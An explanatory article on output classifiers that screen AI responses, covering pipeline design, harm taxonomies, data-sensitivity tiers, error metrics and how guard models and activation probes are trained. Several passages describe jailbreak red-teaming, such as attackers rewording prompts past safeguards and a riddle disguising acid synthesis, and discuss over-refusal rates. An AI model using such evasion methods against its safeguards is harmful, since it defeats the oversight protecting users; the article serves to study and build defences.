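# Classifying AI responses by harm category and data sensitivity before release

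## What it means to check a response before release

An output classifier is an automated system that scores all or part of an AI model's response to decide whether the user may see it. Companies that run chatbots and office assistants use output classifiers to hold back harmful text, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and data the reader has no right to see, such as a colleague's salary. The check runs after the model has written some or all of the response.

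Most output classifiers are machine-learning models. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, usually by category. Developers also run output classifiers offline, to clean training data or to grade a model before launch. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, gives latency as the main difference between online and offline use, because online a person is waiting for the answer.

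### One request, step by step

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a decision model called Jev checked the prompts and answers of a small open language model. Jev takes a text and returns a probability that it is harmful. A prompt scoring 0.90 or above was blocked, and one scoring below 0.30 was answered without further checks. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev scored that too, with answers above 0.50 being flagged. The prompt "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, so the model wrote an answer. Jev scored the answer at 0.03 without seeing the question, and the answer was released. A question about how best to choke an opponent in judo scored 0.88 and its answer scored 0.80, so the user would have received no answer.

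Of the 970 test prompts, 720 were labelled harmful. This pipeline blocked 662 prompts at the input stage. The model refused 15 more, the output check blocked 13 answers, and 280 answers got through. One of the two researchers read the 13 blocked answers and judged 7 harmful and 6 harmless.

Large commercial systems follow the same order with more parts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation involves biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, the "safety reasoner", classifies the response using a written list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's internal activations while it writes. These classifiers can pause delivery to the user until a second check finishes.

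A system can check a response while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, whose output classifier produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word). The text stops as soon as one score passes the threshold. Any such pipeline ends with a rule that either releases the response or blocks it. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, the final stage makes this decision without reusing the earlier verdict on the prompt, and it replaces a blocked response with a safe alternative. Other systems send the request to a less capable model instead.

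### Refusals, prompt filters and later review

Users who get no answer rarely know which part of the system stopped it, and published figures often don't separate these parts either. Trained refusal comes from the model itself, which developers train to decline certain requests. It writes something like "I can't help with that", which an output classifier should let through because it harms nobody. A prompt filter, or input classifier, scores the request before the model writes anything. An output classifier scores what the model wrote. Other review happens after the response is released. OpenAI, for example, escalates accounts that cross set risk levels to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, and it can restrict or ban those accounts. This may prevent further harmful answers, but it can't stop the ones already sent.

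The outer checks can be separated from the model. Anthropic (2026) released one model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity.

Trained refusal also changes between model versions. On OpenAI's tests with severe biology prompts, the share of safe responses fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. On harmless biology prompts, the share of responses without a needless refusal rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. Most users would welcome that trade, but it leaves slightly more unsafe responses for the outer checks to catch.

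Sharma and colleagues tried to measure each layer's contribution using a sample of prompts from a red-team test, in which people had tried to break the safeguards for money. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Trained refusal lowered that to about 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both input and output classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. These figures probably understate the benefit of trained refusal, because the attackers had reworded their questions to get past safeguards, often until little harm was left in them. They also make the classifiers look better than they were, because this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The layers also overlap. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that seven prompt monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to flag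 harmful requests the model would refuse anyway as harmful requests it would answer.

Guard models can answer these questions separately. *WildGuard* (2024) separately assesses whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The third assessment is necessary because a harmless response may be either a refusal or a good answer. *GLiGuard* (2026) also detects refusals separately, and when it detects one, it labels the response safe regardless of the response's other score.

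### Why the prompt is not enough

A prompt filter can stop a request before the system does any work on an answer. The usual justification for checking the output anyway is that an alarming request often gets a harmless answer. Li and Zhan (2026), who work on models that take both images and text, point out in *Safe Responses Matter* that a harmful request may lead to a refusal, a lecture about the law, or real help, and that a prompt filter blocks all three. Their cases don't include the opposite problem, in which a harmless request gets a harmful answer.

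For the Microsoft study *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, and the researchers sent each one to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters off. Annotators then labelled prompts and responses independently for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, each on a four-step scale from safe to high. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of the pairs and equally severe in 36%. It was more severe in 40 pairs (3.2%), and in 32 of those the annotators had rated the prompt entirely safe. One such prompt stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument first used in early modern Europe. The model agreed and explained how the device crushed fingers and broke bones, which the annotators rated as medium violence.

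In these data, an operator who reviewed responses only when the prompt looked harmful would have reviewed 854 responses, found 109 harmful ones, and missed the other 32.

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Of the 32 missed responses, 29 were at the lowest harmful level and none at the highest, and all seven of the most severe responses followed prompts that already showed some sign of harm. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and level, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic. Still, the effect doesn't seem limited to those two models. Hu and colleagues ran 600 public prompts through six others, using an AI grader instead of people, and found that between 3.5% and 9.7% of responses were more severe than their prompts.

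Responses are harder to judge than prompts. GPT-5, working from a written rubric, found 92% of the harm labels that people had given to prompts but only 48% of those they had given to responses. When it marked a response as harmful, it was right 23% of the time. Many of its mistakes were on educational or explanatory answers about disturbing subjects. Some harmful responses also look harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a riddle about "winter's breath", whose answer seems whimsical until the reader knows that the riddle stands for making hydrochloric acid. The paper's newer classifier therefore evaluates each response together with the conversation that led to it.

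### Harm and data sensitivity

Whether a response is harmful depends mostly on its content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of its system, contrasts a recipe for mustard, which is fine, with a recipe for mustard gas, which is not, more or less regardless of who asks. Data sensitivity also depends on the reader. The same salary table is routine for payroll staff but a leak if shown to a colleague outside payroll. Organisations handle this with sensitivity tiers, such as public, internal, confidential and secret, that determine who may see a piece of data. A sensitivity check therefore requires information about who is reading and what they may see, in addition to the text of the response.

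The distinction is not perfectly clear, because harm can also depend partly on the reader. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers and life-science organisations some help that it withholds from everyone else, because the same knowledge is useful to both defenders and attackers. It also restricts sexual content and gore further for users it believes may be under 18.

Sensitive data can be easier to detect than harm when the secret is an exact string, such as a password. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on a filter that compared each response with a fixed list of known secrets. However an attacker asks for a secret, the filter only has to check the response against a short list. That advantage probably disappears when nobody has listed the confidential information, or when the model can paraphrase it, as with the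 gist of a merger memo. Some systems nonetheless use one component for both checks. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a single language model checks for both harmful responses and disclosure of confidential information as the last step before the user.

### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Either kind of check has four possible outcomes, two correct and two incorrect. The counts below are invented for a system that produces 10,000 responses, 100 of which should not be released.

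| | Fit to release | Unfit to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 9,801 (rightly released) | 20 (false negatives) | 9,821 |
| Flagged and withheld | 99 (false positives) | 80 (rightly withheld) | 179 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of unfit responses that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged responses that are in fact unfit: 80 of 179, or about 45%.
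- The false positive rate is the share of fit responses that the classifier flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.
- The flag rate is the share of all responses that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly: 179 of 10,000, or 1.79%.

This classifier wrongly blocks only about one in a hundred harmless responses, but most of the responses it blocks are harmless because harmless responses outnumber unfit ones by 99 to 1.

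The flag rate is the easiest of the four to obtain, since it only requires counting flags, not judging whether they are correct. Developers often publish it as a "refusal rate", and readers then mistake it for a rate of false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05%, which they define as "the proportion of queries refused" and elsewhere call a refusal rate. The figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on live traffic but its flags have no effect, and it includes any flags that were correct. Sharma and colleagues describe the 44% of traffic that their prototype refused as a "false-positive rate".

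The meaning of their better-known figure, 0.38%, has changed in a similar way. It originally measured the increase in refusals, in percentage points, across 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. Anthropic's announcement uses it to illustrate over-refusal of harmless queries, and Cunningham and colleagues cite it as the older system's refusal rate.

A flag rate caps false alarms as a share of all traffic, which is useful when the rate is very low, but it doesn't measure recall. A classifier that flagged 10 unfit responses and 169 fit ones would have the same 1.79% flag rate as the one in the table, but would miss 90 unfit responses instead of 20. The rate also depends on the unit counted. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback to another model. A single flag, correct or not, is enough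 to exclude a long session from that group.

Refusal rates can also include the model's own refusals as well as what the filters block. In their test, Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted 10 of 250 harmless prompts as unanswered. The prompt filter blocked one, the output check blocked six, and they attributed the other three to refusals by the model. One of those three was an ordinary answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties, which a keyword search had misread as a refusal.

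### What each kind of evidence can measure

A test on labelled examples can fill in every cell of the table, because people have already decided which responses are fit to release. It gives recall and the false positive rate directly. The precision it gives applies less well to other data, because precision depends on how many harmful examples the builders included. Test sets are also often hard on purpose, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its challenging conversations "are not representative of average production traffic".

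Red-team tests measure false negatives under adversarial pressure, naturally counted in hours and attempts. Cunningham and colleagues found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on their final system. This figure indicates how much work an attacker needs, but not how likely a given harmful response is to get out, and it does not measure false positives.

Live traffic has the real mix of requests, so it gives the real flag rate and, if people read the flagged responses, the real precision. Recall is much harder to measure because the misses are among the released responses. With the counts in the table, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen released responses would find, on average, about two of the 20 misses. OpenAI instead has a new model rewrite the last reply in past conversations and grades the results automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns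 with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. This figure estimates how often the model writes such text before any outer check acts on it.

Theory can establish how the rates constrain one another and what no filter could achieve under stated assumptions, but it cannot supply the error rate of any particular product. An incident proves that a real system failed and may reveal how, but it doesn't show how often the system fails, because news reports rarely cover the responses it handled correctly.

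## Harm categories and sensitivity tiers

Before a classifier can be trained to detect unfit responses, somebody has to write down what makes a response unfit. Developers use this written scheme to label both the examples the classifier learns from and the examples used to test it. If the scheme puts some responses in the wrong category, the classifier will block or release the wrong responses however well it learns. Testing won't reveal the problem, because the test labels come from the same scheme.

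### Lists of topics

Most guard models sort harm by topic. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 14 categories. Its documentation page, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, defines each in a sentence or so. Thirteen come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. Meta added the fourteenth, abuse of tools that run code.

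The field has no agreed list of harm categories, but *SalamahBench* (2026) describes the MLCommons list as a reference point for several leading AI companies. Researchers also still use Meta's list. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted harmful prompts by its 14 categories to study how models refuse.

The test for an unsafe response varies by category. For most crimes, and for weapons and self-harm, a response is unsafe if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" the act. For sexual content, it is unsafe if it contains erotica. For defamation and elections, it is unsafe only if it is false, which a classifier often can't tell from the text. Meta recommends more complex systems for uses where errors about defamation, intellectual property or elections would matter a lot.

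Whether a classifier is right to flag a borderline response often depends on which test is used. Microsoft's annotators rated the thumbscrew answer as medium violence, but it would probably be safe under Meta's definitions because it explains a torture device without recommending its use.

MLCommons has since changed its own list. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes the consortium's safety benchmark, has 12 categories and now puts elections under specialized advice. Meta's definition counts a response about elections as unsafe if it gets the facts wrong, whereas under AILuminate's even the correct time and place to vote is unacceptable without a disclaimer or a link to an official source. Medical advice is treated similarly, with labellers told to check for a disclaimer and ignore accuracy. However good the classifier, a response that follows these rules can therefore pass with a dangerous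 dose and a disclaimer, while one with the correct dose and no disclaimer fails.

*AILuminate* also separates two "contextual" categories, sexual content and specialized advice, which an operator may switch off. Erotica, for example, may be the purpose of one product but unacceptable in one for children.

More problems arise when a guard model is built on one list of harm categories and tested on another. *Shieldstral* (2026) compares two taxonomies that divide weapons differently, one of which puts child safety under health. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine datasets into 15 categories and found that translating the old labels into the new categories introduced errors. The researchers had three AI models relabel the examples and sent the cases where the models disagreed to human experts.

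A general harm list can omit local rules. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its test cases on 17 regulatory documents from 13 jurisdictions. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 caught 5% of the responses that broke a rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that takes the operator's policy as input, caught 44% when given the relevant rule. The responses were deliberately borderline, and some rules concern how companies develop and deploy AI, which a list of harmful content wouldn't cover. Even so, an operator who needs to enforce a local rule probably shouldn't expect a general harm list to include it.

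### Grades within a topic

A topic label doesn't determine whether a response is harmful, since nearly every harmful topic has legitimate uses. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model for prompts, states, "A taxonomy labels data, it does not specify a decision boundary." Its developers split their policies into 2,940 subcategories and listed, for each harmful one, the harmless requests most like it. Requests about arson, for example, share words such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern" with requests about fire investigation. Finer categories also create problems, including too few examples in each and inconsistent boundaries between them.

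Another approach is to grade content within one topic, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity in Claude Fable 5. Almost any cybersecurity skill can serve both attackers and defenders. In the table, penetration testing means breaking into a system to test its defences, and an exploit is code that attacks a system through a software flaw.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system; writing or debugging malware | Block |
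| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; escaping from a virtual machine | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding; installing patches; explaining historical flaws | Allow |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than they help defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading security software, but it prohibits them because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

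High-risk dual use is the hardest class to judge from text. A hired tester and a criminal may need the same exploit, and the difference is who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed. Since Anthropic can't yet reliably restrict these skills to people it trusts, it blocks both, knowing that many of the people it turns away have legitimate work. Low-risk uses tend towards defence. Anthropic deliberately blocks some of them, though they are probably harmless, as a safety margin to reduce the amount of harmful content that gets through. Any block in the benign class is a false positive.

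Anthropic treats finding a software flaw more leniently than exploiting one. It argues that when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly, defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the report, whereas an exploit is already a means of attack. But attackers can also build exploits from public reports and patches, so Anthropic treats a flaw as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and as low-risk if they can.

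That makes the class depend on facts outside the response. As other companies' models improve, the same answer moves from high-risk to low-risk, and old test labels go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in 2021. On its draft scale for rating jailbreaks (techniques that get round a model's safeguards), a jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell would have rated high in December 2021. It would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

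Grades also put similar activities in different classes. Reverse engineering malware is classed as benign and debugging it as prohibited, yet an explanation of why a piece of malware crashes could serve either purpose. The four classes cover only cybersecurity, so other classifiers handle harms such as scams that involve no malware.

A middle label between safe and unsafe can show where people disagree about policy. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. To find controversial examples, the developers trained a stricter and a more lenient model and looked for cases that the two labeled differently. An operator can then decide whether to treat "controversial" as safe or unsafe.

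Test results for prompts changed a great deal depending on whether "controversial" counted as unsafe or safe. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. On prompts from the Aegis dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 91.4 when controversial counted as unsafe and 76.0 when it counted as safe. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, counting it as unsafe gave the lower score, 68.8 compared with 81.3. A buyer comparing guard models on either dataset would partly be measuring how strict the dataset's labellers were. The choice mattered less for responses, where it changed the score by at most 6.3 points on any of the seven English test sets.

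### Sensitivity levels and types of data

Governments usually grade information by how much damage its disclosure would do. The United States has three classified levels. Disclosure could damage national security if the information is Confidential, cause serious damage if it is Secret, and cause exceptionally grave damage if it is Top Secret. Everything else is unclassified. A security clearance sets the highest level a person may read, but the person must also need a particular document for their work.

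Companies write their own labels. Microsoft's documentation for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, uses the example of an imaginary company, Contoso, whose labels are Public, Internal, Confidential, Highly Confidential and Personal. The same word can mean different things in different schemes. "Confidential" is the lowest classified level in the US government but the second-highest of Contoso's four graded labels.

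The "Personal" label doesn't fit Contoso's sensitivity order. Microsoft lists it last, after Public, but Contoso's policy stops Copilot from using the contents of Personal or Highly Confidential items in its summaries. A simpler rule that blocked only the top level would let Copilot use the contents of Personal files.

Another kind of scheme classifies personal data by type. Microsoft's examples include credit card, passport and social security numbers, and a company can add its own types. Software can search for many of these without knowing where the text came from. In Copilot, the data-type rules apply to users' prompts, and the label rules apply to stored files and emails. Neither set of rules checks the finished response. How a response should inherit a label from its source documents is a separate problem.

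Sensitivity levels are ordered, so a system can compare the response's level with the highest level the reader may see. A mistaken label can be too low or too high, by one level or several. If someone labels a Secret document Confidential, people without Secret clearance may see it, while labeling it Top Secret blocks people who should be able to read it.

Harm topics aren't ordered the way sensitivity tiers are. Permission to read erotica doesn't imply permission to read bomb instructions, so an operator has to decide on each topic separately. Confusing two topics may do no damage if the system blocks both. In *AILuminate*, labellers only have to judge whether a response is unacceptable under any category, and needn't say which.

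Developers sometimes sort harm topics into tiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* puts chemical weapons and child sexual abuse material in a "critical" tier, where the developers accept very few exceptions. Hate speech and support for people at risk of self-harm go in a "sensitive" tier, where context matters more and false positives are a serious concern. The tiers shape the training data, but the model outputs only "safe" or "unsafe".

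### One response under five schemes

Suppose an employee asks an office AI assistant why the payroll system is offline. The assistant reads a security audit labelled Highly Confidential and writes: "The payroll server still has the Log4Shell flaw. Dana Reyes usually patches it but is on sick leave until March, so please ask the on-call team to install the update tonight."

| Scheme | Likely label | Reason |
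|---|---|---|
| Fourteen hazard categories | Safe | It helps nobody commit a crime, and news of sick leave probably doesn't threaten Dana's security |
| Four cyber classes | Benign | It recommends a patch for a well-known flaw |
| US government levels | Unclassified | It has no bearing on national security |
| Contoso's labels | Highly Confidential | It repeats a finding from the audit, if the audit's label carries over |
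| Personal-data types | Depends on the list | It has no card, passport or social security number, but it does have health information |

Releasing this answer is correct under the first three schemes but a false negative under Contoso's labels. The cyber classes are based on what a reader could do with this kind of knowledge anywhere, and patching Log4Shell is ordinary maintenance. Contoso is worried because the answer reveals that one particular server is still vulnerable, which could help an attacker.

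Small changes affect the schemes differently. Adding a working exploit would move the response from benign to high-risk dual use, and probably into non-violent crimes on Meta's list, without changing its confidentiality. Publishing the audit would remove the reason to keep the response confidential but would not change its cyber class. Neither label can be inferred from the other, so a combined check needs at least two.

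### When people disagree about a label

People apply even an agreed scheme differently. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of safety decisions about images and text, two people chose whether a system should allow, warn, send for review or refuse. They chose the same option in 23,787 of 27,819 cases (85.5%).

Disagreement on this scale limits what we can learn from a test. If the two people are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, then with two possible labels they are both right or both wrong with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is each person's probability of being right. Agreement of 85.5% therefore means that each is right about 92% of the time, and the figure is almost the same with four labels. A perfect classifier would score only about 92% against one person's labels. A score of 95% would suggest that the classifier had learned some of that person's mistakes.

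Test builders can raise this ceiling by having someone settle the disputed cases. In *Guarding with Judgment*, 4,964 cases went to this extra stage, including 932 where the two human labellers agreed but an AI model's assessment differed. This helps less when the labellers misunderstand the rule in the same way, or when they understand it but disagree about which borderline cases it covers.

Average agreement between labellers hides large differences between test sets. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three people labelled responses using the MLCommons policy, and all three agreed 87.7% of the time on average across nine test sets. They always agreed on two of the sets, but only 64% of the time on the hardest. Zhao and colleagues found that people matched their dataset's labels 81.6% of the time. The researchers had already removed every case on which fewer than four of five AI labellers agreed,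 so agreement on the original cases was probably lower.

AI labellers disagree with one another too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that every pair of models compared disagreed on 10% to 20% of examples in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. The researchers expect people to disagree more often.

Label errors matter most when a classifier's error rate is already low. If one in every 100 responses labelled harmless is in fact harmful, a perfect classifier will appear to have a false positive rate of 1%. Label errors can also make a classifier appear to miss harmful responses. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviews its model's remaining errors and concludes that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the test labels. The model's developers had an obvious interest in that result, but it is plausible given how often labellers disagree.

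Clear instructions help labellers, but can also change which responses count as harmful. *AILuminate* tells labellers to follow the policy instead of their own beliefs and says they tend to mark ambiguous content as benign. This should make the labels more consistent, but a cautious classifier that flags ambiguous responses will appear to raise more false alarms.

### China's limits on both errors

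China has set numerical limits for both wrongful answers and wrongful refusals. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). That document was the basis for the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The figures here come from an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

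The standard puts harmful content and some kinds of confidential information in a single list of 31 types of risk, which includes inciting subversion, discriminating by age, disclosing trade secrets and infringing privacy. At least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. An appendix of reference methods adds two refusal tests, in which a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

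For the second test, the questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health, so a model can't pass by refusing everything that touches on a sensitive subject. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set, and the limit allows 15 wrongful refusals in a sample of 300. A model that wrongly refuses 7% of such questions would still pass by chance about one time in ten.

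These figures apply to the model's output before any other processing, so they don't measure an output classifier. CSET also considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures.

Testing refusals avoids some of the disagreement between labellers, because recognising a refusal is much easier than deciding whether an answer is harmful. When two of the researchers in Li and colleagues' study judged whether 100 responses had complied fully, partly or not at all, they agreed every time. The difficult part is deciding beforehand which questions a model should refuse.

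## How classifiers for harmful responses are built

Since 2022, developers have found several ways to turn a written policy into a classifier. OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier scored each text separately on a fixed set of categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. It had learned these categories from labelled examples, so redefining one meant labelling more examples and retraining the classifier.

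In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned (trained further on one task) to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and name the category. The list of categories was part of the model's prompt, so an operator could edit it without retraining. In January 2025 Anthropic published a method in which language models generate training examples from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about permitted and forbidden content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads the operator's policy each time it judges a text and reasons about the case before giving a verdict. To change the policy, the operator only has to edit the wording.

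Reasoning about every response is slow and expensive, and most responses are nowhere near a policy boundary. Anthropic and OpenAI now both screen traffic with a method that uses little compute and pass a small or suspicious part of the traffic to a larger model.

### From written rules to training examples

Sharma and colleagues wrote one list of harmful content and one of harmless content. In their example about chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless list includes naming common medicines, explaining the properties of household chemicals and teaching high-school chemistry. The researchers consider the harmless list essential for limiting needless refusals. Without it, most of the classifier's training examples about chemistry would be harmful, and it would probably learn to flag chemistry in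 general.

The lists become training data in six steps:

1. A language model writes requests that cover the categories on both lists. This is a "helpful-only" model, which its developers have trained to be useful but not to refuse.
2. The model writes harmful and harmless answers to the requests.
3. A language model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
4. Software makes variants of the examples by translating or rewording them, changing the operator's standing instructions, or adding known jailbreak techniques. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
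5. A language model reads descriptions of known attacks and writes new ones, which also go into the training data.
6. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text. Anthropic collected this from contractors and did not use its customers' conversations.

Each generated example takes its label from the instruction that produced it, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. Some of those labels will be wrong. For example, a model asked for a harmful answer may write something too vague to help anyone, and a filter that looks for refusals would probably keep it labeled as harmful. Generated conversations also differ from real ones, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to real traffic could improve their newer classifiers.

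The main advantage is that developers can adapt quickly when the policy changes, by editing the lists, generating new data and training again. Sharma and colleagues first built classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then wrote a new constitution for chemical weapons alone and repeated the process.

Their prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. They then greatly expanded the harmless list, added more kinds of variation and reset the thresholds, and a new version covering the same range of weapons refused 1.74%. Since they made these changes together, it isn't clear how much each one helped, but none of them required a new kind of classifier.

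A simpler method is to give a general-purpose model instructions for judging responses, without training it for the task. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three ways: with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 examples from their training data. Their fine-tuned classifiers used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, yet blocked more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run than any of the three. This comparison is weak evidence about gpt-oss-safeguard, because OpenAI trained that model specifically to apply written policies.

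The researchers trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones had higher recall on jailbreaks when false positives were held below a fixed limit. More training data and more kinds of variation generally raised recall too.

### Scoring an unfinished response

The training labels describe whole responses, but a classifier that works while the model is writing has to give a score before the response is complete. Sharma and colleagues added a small component to a language model to output a score at every token, and trained each score to predict the label of the complete response.

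The measure of error, or loss, that training reduces has two parts:

loss = *λ* × (next-token loss) + Σ (classification loss at each token)

The next-token loss is from the language model's original task, predicting the next token. It discourages the model from changing too much, and *λ* sets its weight. The classification loss is binary cross-entropy. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that the response is harmful, the loss is −ln *p* when the response is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is harmless. A confident mistake therefore produces a large loss. For a harmful response, the loss is about 3.9 when *p* is 0.02 and about 0.02 when *p* is 0.98.

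The developers then had to choose which probability to use at each token. One option is the current score. Another is the highest score so far, so that scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. The highest score matches how the system works in practice, because once it has stopped a response at 0.8, a later score of 0.3 can't restart it. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, however, since only the highest-scoring token receives any correction. The researchers blended the two:

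*p* = (1 − *ω*) × (current score) + *ω* × (highest score so far)

The weight *ω* rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Training therefore corrects every token early on and resembles real use later.

The last step is setting the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate for longer conversations, and the rate for single questions could not exceed 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, they could add at most 5 percentage points. The developer decides what false positive rate is tolerable and accepts whatever recall that allows.

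### Reading the response with the conversation

An answer such as "Yes, but use twice as much and leave it overnight" could be about bread dough or a dangerous chemical. A classifier given only the answer cannot tell which. Changing its threshold does not help because the text is identical in both cases, so the classifier either blocks harmless answers or releases harmful ones.

An exchange classifier reads the response together with the conversation that led to it. It first scores the user's request alone. As the model writes the response, the classifier scores it in small batches of tokens, reading each batch with everything that came before. It keeps its earlier calculations in memory so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

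Seeing the response also helps a classifier identify harmful requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that some requests that a prompt filter had missed became recognisable as harmful once the model began to answer. An exchange classifier can still catch these because it keeps running after an input classifier has finished.

The researchers built their response classifier from an existing input classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5. They gave it the response as well as the request, and did no special training for the new task.

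In red-team tests, attackers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the exchange classifier as in the older pair of separate input and output classifiers. Context is probably part of the reason, but the older output classifier also used a smaller model than the exchange classifier. The counts were also small, with 13 vulnerabilities in the older system and two in the exchange classifier. Given the number of attempts on each, two equally vulnerable systems would produce a result this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four.

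The exchange classifier refused less live traffic than the older pair did, so alarming questions don't seem to have caused a serious problem with false alarms on harmless answers. Its main drawback was that it needed 50% more computation, because a larger model read every response.

### A probe inside the model

A separate classifier repeats a lot of the guarded model's work. The guarded model has already processed the entire conversation to write its next token. Each of its layers has produced activations, which are long lists of numbers that the next layer uses. An activation probe calculates a score from these numbers, so it doesn't need to process the text again.

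The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. At token *t*, it calculates

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

where *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations from every layer, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The result *z*ₜ is a logit, a score that can be any positive or negative number. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) converts it to a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of 4 about 98%, and a logit of −4 about 2%.

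Single tokens can produce misleading scores, and in a system that stops the text at the first high score, one bad token is enough to block a good answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the logit over the latest 16 tokens:

*m*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose that 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and the latest has a logit of 8. On its own, the latest token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average logit is −1.4, which gives a probability of about 20%. If the text has turned harmful and the following tokens also have a logit of 8, the average becomes positive at the fourth token with a logit of 8, so averaging causes a short delay.

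In deployment, the researchers used an exponential moving average, which blends the previous average with the newest logit. This has a similar effect, but the system has to store only one number instead of the last 16 logits.

### Why the loss is weighted

Training the probe raises the same difficulty as training the output classifier, because the label applies to the whole exchange. Suppose a model answers a question about a restricted chemical twice, and both answers open with the same paragraph on the chemical's industrial uses. One answer then covers its history, and the other gives instructions for making it. The first exchange is labeled harmless and the second harmful, so the same opening paragraph appears in training under both labels.

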